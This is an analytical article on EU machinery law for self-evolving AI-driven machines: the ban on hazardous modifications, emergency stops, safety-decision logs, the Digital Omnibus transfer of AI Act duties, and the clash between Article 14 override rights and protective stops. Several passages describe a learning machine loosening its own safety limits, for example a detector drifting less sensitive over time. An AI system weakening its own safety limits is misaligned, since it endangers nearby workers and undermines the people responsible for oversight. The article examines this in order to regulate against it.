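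The Regulation also requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe. It does not specify who should be able to do this or how quickly. A manufacturer that could correct its robots only through an online update would have trouble complying, since the connection might fail. Corrections must presumably respect the ban on hazardous modifications, so a technician may restore a limit that the machine has loosened but may not loosen a correct one.

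Nearly all machines need an emergency stop. It must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. But the European Union treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. In the robot example, the worker and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, so they would cover the 1.09 metres in about 0.4 seconds. Hardly anyone could notice the danger and reach a button in that time, so the worker could not rely on the emergency stop alone.

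The Regulation also requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands long periods of concentration, which is close to Bainbridge's advice. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine should tell operators what it is about to do and why.

People sometimes need to override a protection. If a robot stops with its arm against a trapped worker, for example, someone may have to move it while the worker is well inside the safety distance. Annex III allows a special mode for working with a protective device disabled. Selecting this mode must disable all other modes. Hazardous functions may then run only under reduced-risk conditions and while someone keeps holding the control. If the manufacturer cannot meet all these conditions, the mode must activate other protection. The Lufthansa crew whose aircraft kept pushing its nose down had no comparable way to switch off the protection.

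### Records that workers may not see

Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. A separate log of interventions and new versions of safety software must cover five years after each upload. Machines must also collect evidence of changes to their software or its configuration.

A year of records may not be enough to trace slow changes. If a learned detector gradually becomes less sensitive over 18 months and then misses someone, the records of the first six months may be gone. The five-year log might not help, because it is unclear whether a change the machine learns by itself counts as an intervention or an upload.

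The decision data and the five-year log may also be used only to show an authority that the machine complies, after the authority has given reasons for its request. Section 1.2.1 gives injured workers and union safety representatives no right to see them. Accident investigators could still get the data through the authority, but only if the authority asked for it.

### The Digital Omnibus

A machine with an AI safety component would originally also have come under the AI Act of 2024, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped most of those duties from applying directly to machinery. A few provisions of the AI Act still apply, including the one that determines which systems in products are high-risk.

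The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The act must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the governments have two months to object and can extend this by another two, so the Commission would need to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline.

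The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and robustness. It must also cover quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list leaves out Article 26, which sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI, such as assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This omission is understandable because the Machinery Regulation is mainly about how manufacturers design and sell machines, but a well-designed stop control is of little use if the employer has put nobody in charge of it.

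### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves strangely, and remain aware that they may trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it safely. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

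Article 14 protects people from AI by giving them power over it, whereas section 1.2.1 also protects them from an operator who weakens a safeguard. The two provisions are compatible when a person wants to stop a robot or make it more cautious.

A general right to reverse an AI system's output could conflict with Section 1.2.1 when that output is itself a protective action. If a vision system stops a robot because it has detected a hand, such a right would let an operator send the arm forward again. Under Section 1.2.1, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. The operator may be right that the "hand" is a glove on a shelf, but should have to check and then restart the machine deliberately.

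The Commission should therefore say in Annex III which outputs a person may override at once and which need a check first, because copying Article 14 there would not be enough. Nuclear regulators already make this kind of distinction by letting operators start a protective action freely but setting conditions on stopping one.

Article 14 also requires more of the person than section 1.2.1 does. It suits a program whose recommendations someone can consider before acting on them, but being aware of one's tendency to trust a machine is little help within 0.4 seconds. Oversight of fast machinery is more useful beforehand, when someone decides where the robot may work and whether a new version of its software is ready.

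### Double regulation and the workers' objection

Industry's case for the change is that two laws covered the same device. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, the French body for occupational risks, gives examples such as an anti-collision device or a vision system that detects people. The manufacturer might have had to assess the AI component under the AI Act and then the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. In principle, one assessment should now be enough. BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* also describes the Omnibus as resolving double regulation.

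The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) made the opposing case in Social Europe in August 2026. It describes an imaginary forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time. There is no record, so nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the program was at fault. The ETUC says sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry led to the change, and that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork.

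That last point is correct. The AI Act lets companies combine its risk and quality procedures with those they already follow under other laws. This option may not have removed every overlap, but it weakens the claim that machinery had to be taken out of the Act.

The ETUC goes too far in saying that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Section 1.2.1 requires records of safety decisions in self-evolving systems, and its ban on hazardous modifications expressly covers learning. If the forklift's AI counted as self-evolving, there should be a record of the failure, although the driver might not be allowed to see it. The ETUC's claim is stronger for data quality and quality management, where the Regulation has nothing as detailed as the AI Act.

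It also calls the wait until August 2028 a two-year limbo, but machinery would probably have had to wait just as long if it had stayed under the AI Act. All of the Act was originally due to apply by August 2027, but the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in other products until 2 August 2028, the date by which the delegated act must apply. The disadvantage for machinery is that the AI Act's duties will begin automatically on that date for other products, whereas machinery will have none of them if the Commission is late.

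The ETUC also worries that lawmakers will narrow the definition of a safety component. The Omnibus has already revised it to exclude AI meant only for purposes such as convenience or better performance, unless a failure would endanger people or property. The delegated act will cover only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and the ETUC points out that these are limited to products that need third-party assessment. A narrow reading of "self-evolving" could therefore exempt some frozen networks from both that assessment and the new requirements.

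Besides unions, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, also objected. It said that separate rules for machinery would create legal uncertainty and more bureaucracy instead of less. Its members earn money from testing, but they would probably have work under either law. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety and standards body KAN, notes that the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

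The requirements did overlap, and a single set could be easier to follow and enforce. Whether workers lose protection depends on a delegated act that the Commission has yet to produce. No draft appeared to be public in early December 2026.

### Guidance and standards still to come

Manufacturers also lack detailed instructions for the rule that starts in January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by a compliance software company, follows the Commission's work on an official guide. The Machinery Expert Group, which advises the Commission, approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026. From section 1.2.1, these chapters cover only the five-year log and resistance to outside influences, including attacks, so they leave out the ban on modifying safety limits. As of October, the guide's editors had not agreed on the text about AI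 safety functions.

When the Machinery Expert Group met in April 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its first decision listing harmonised standards under the new Regulation. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, from CECE, the association of construction-equipment makers, reports that the Commission wants to carry over the vast majority of the existing standards. These can help with guards and emergency stops, but they were written for a directive that had no rule on machines that learn.

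According to IBF Solutions, a new standard, EN 50742, is meant to stop unauthorised outside interference from compromising a machine's safety functions. That would make it harder for an attacker to change the robot's safety limit from 1.09 metres to 0.5, but it does not address a change that the robot's own program makes through learning.

EUROGIP said in August that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation. Until they are, manufacturers of high-risk systems may use standards written for the AI Act, once those exist and the Commission has listed them. The ETUC accepts that this gives some continuity but objects that a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, not create one.

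For now, manufacturers have to interpret point (d) themselves and defend their interpretation in the risk assessment. For the robot, the manufacturer would be wise to record the formula, the permitted range of every input and the smallest distance that can result, and to lock the constants. The official guide may eventually confirm or reject this approach, but it will not be legally binding.
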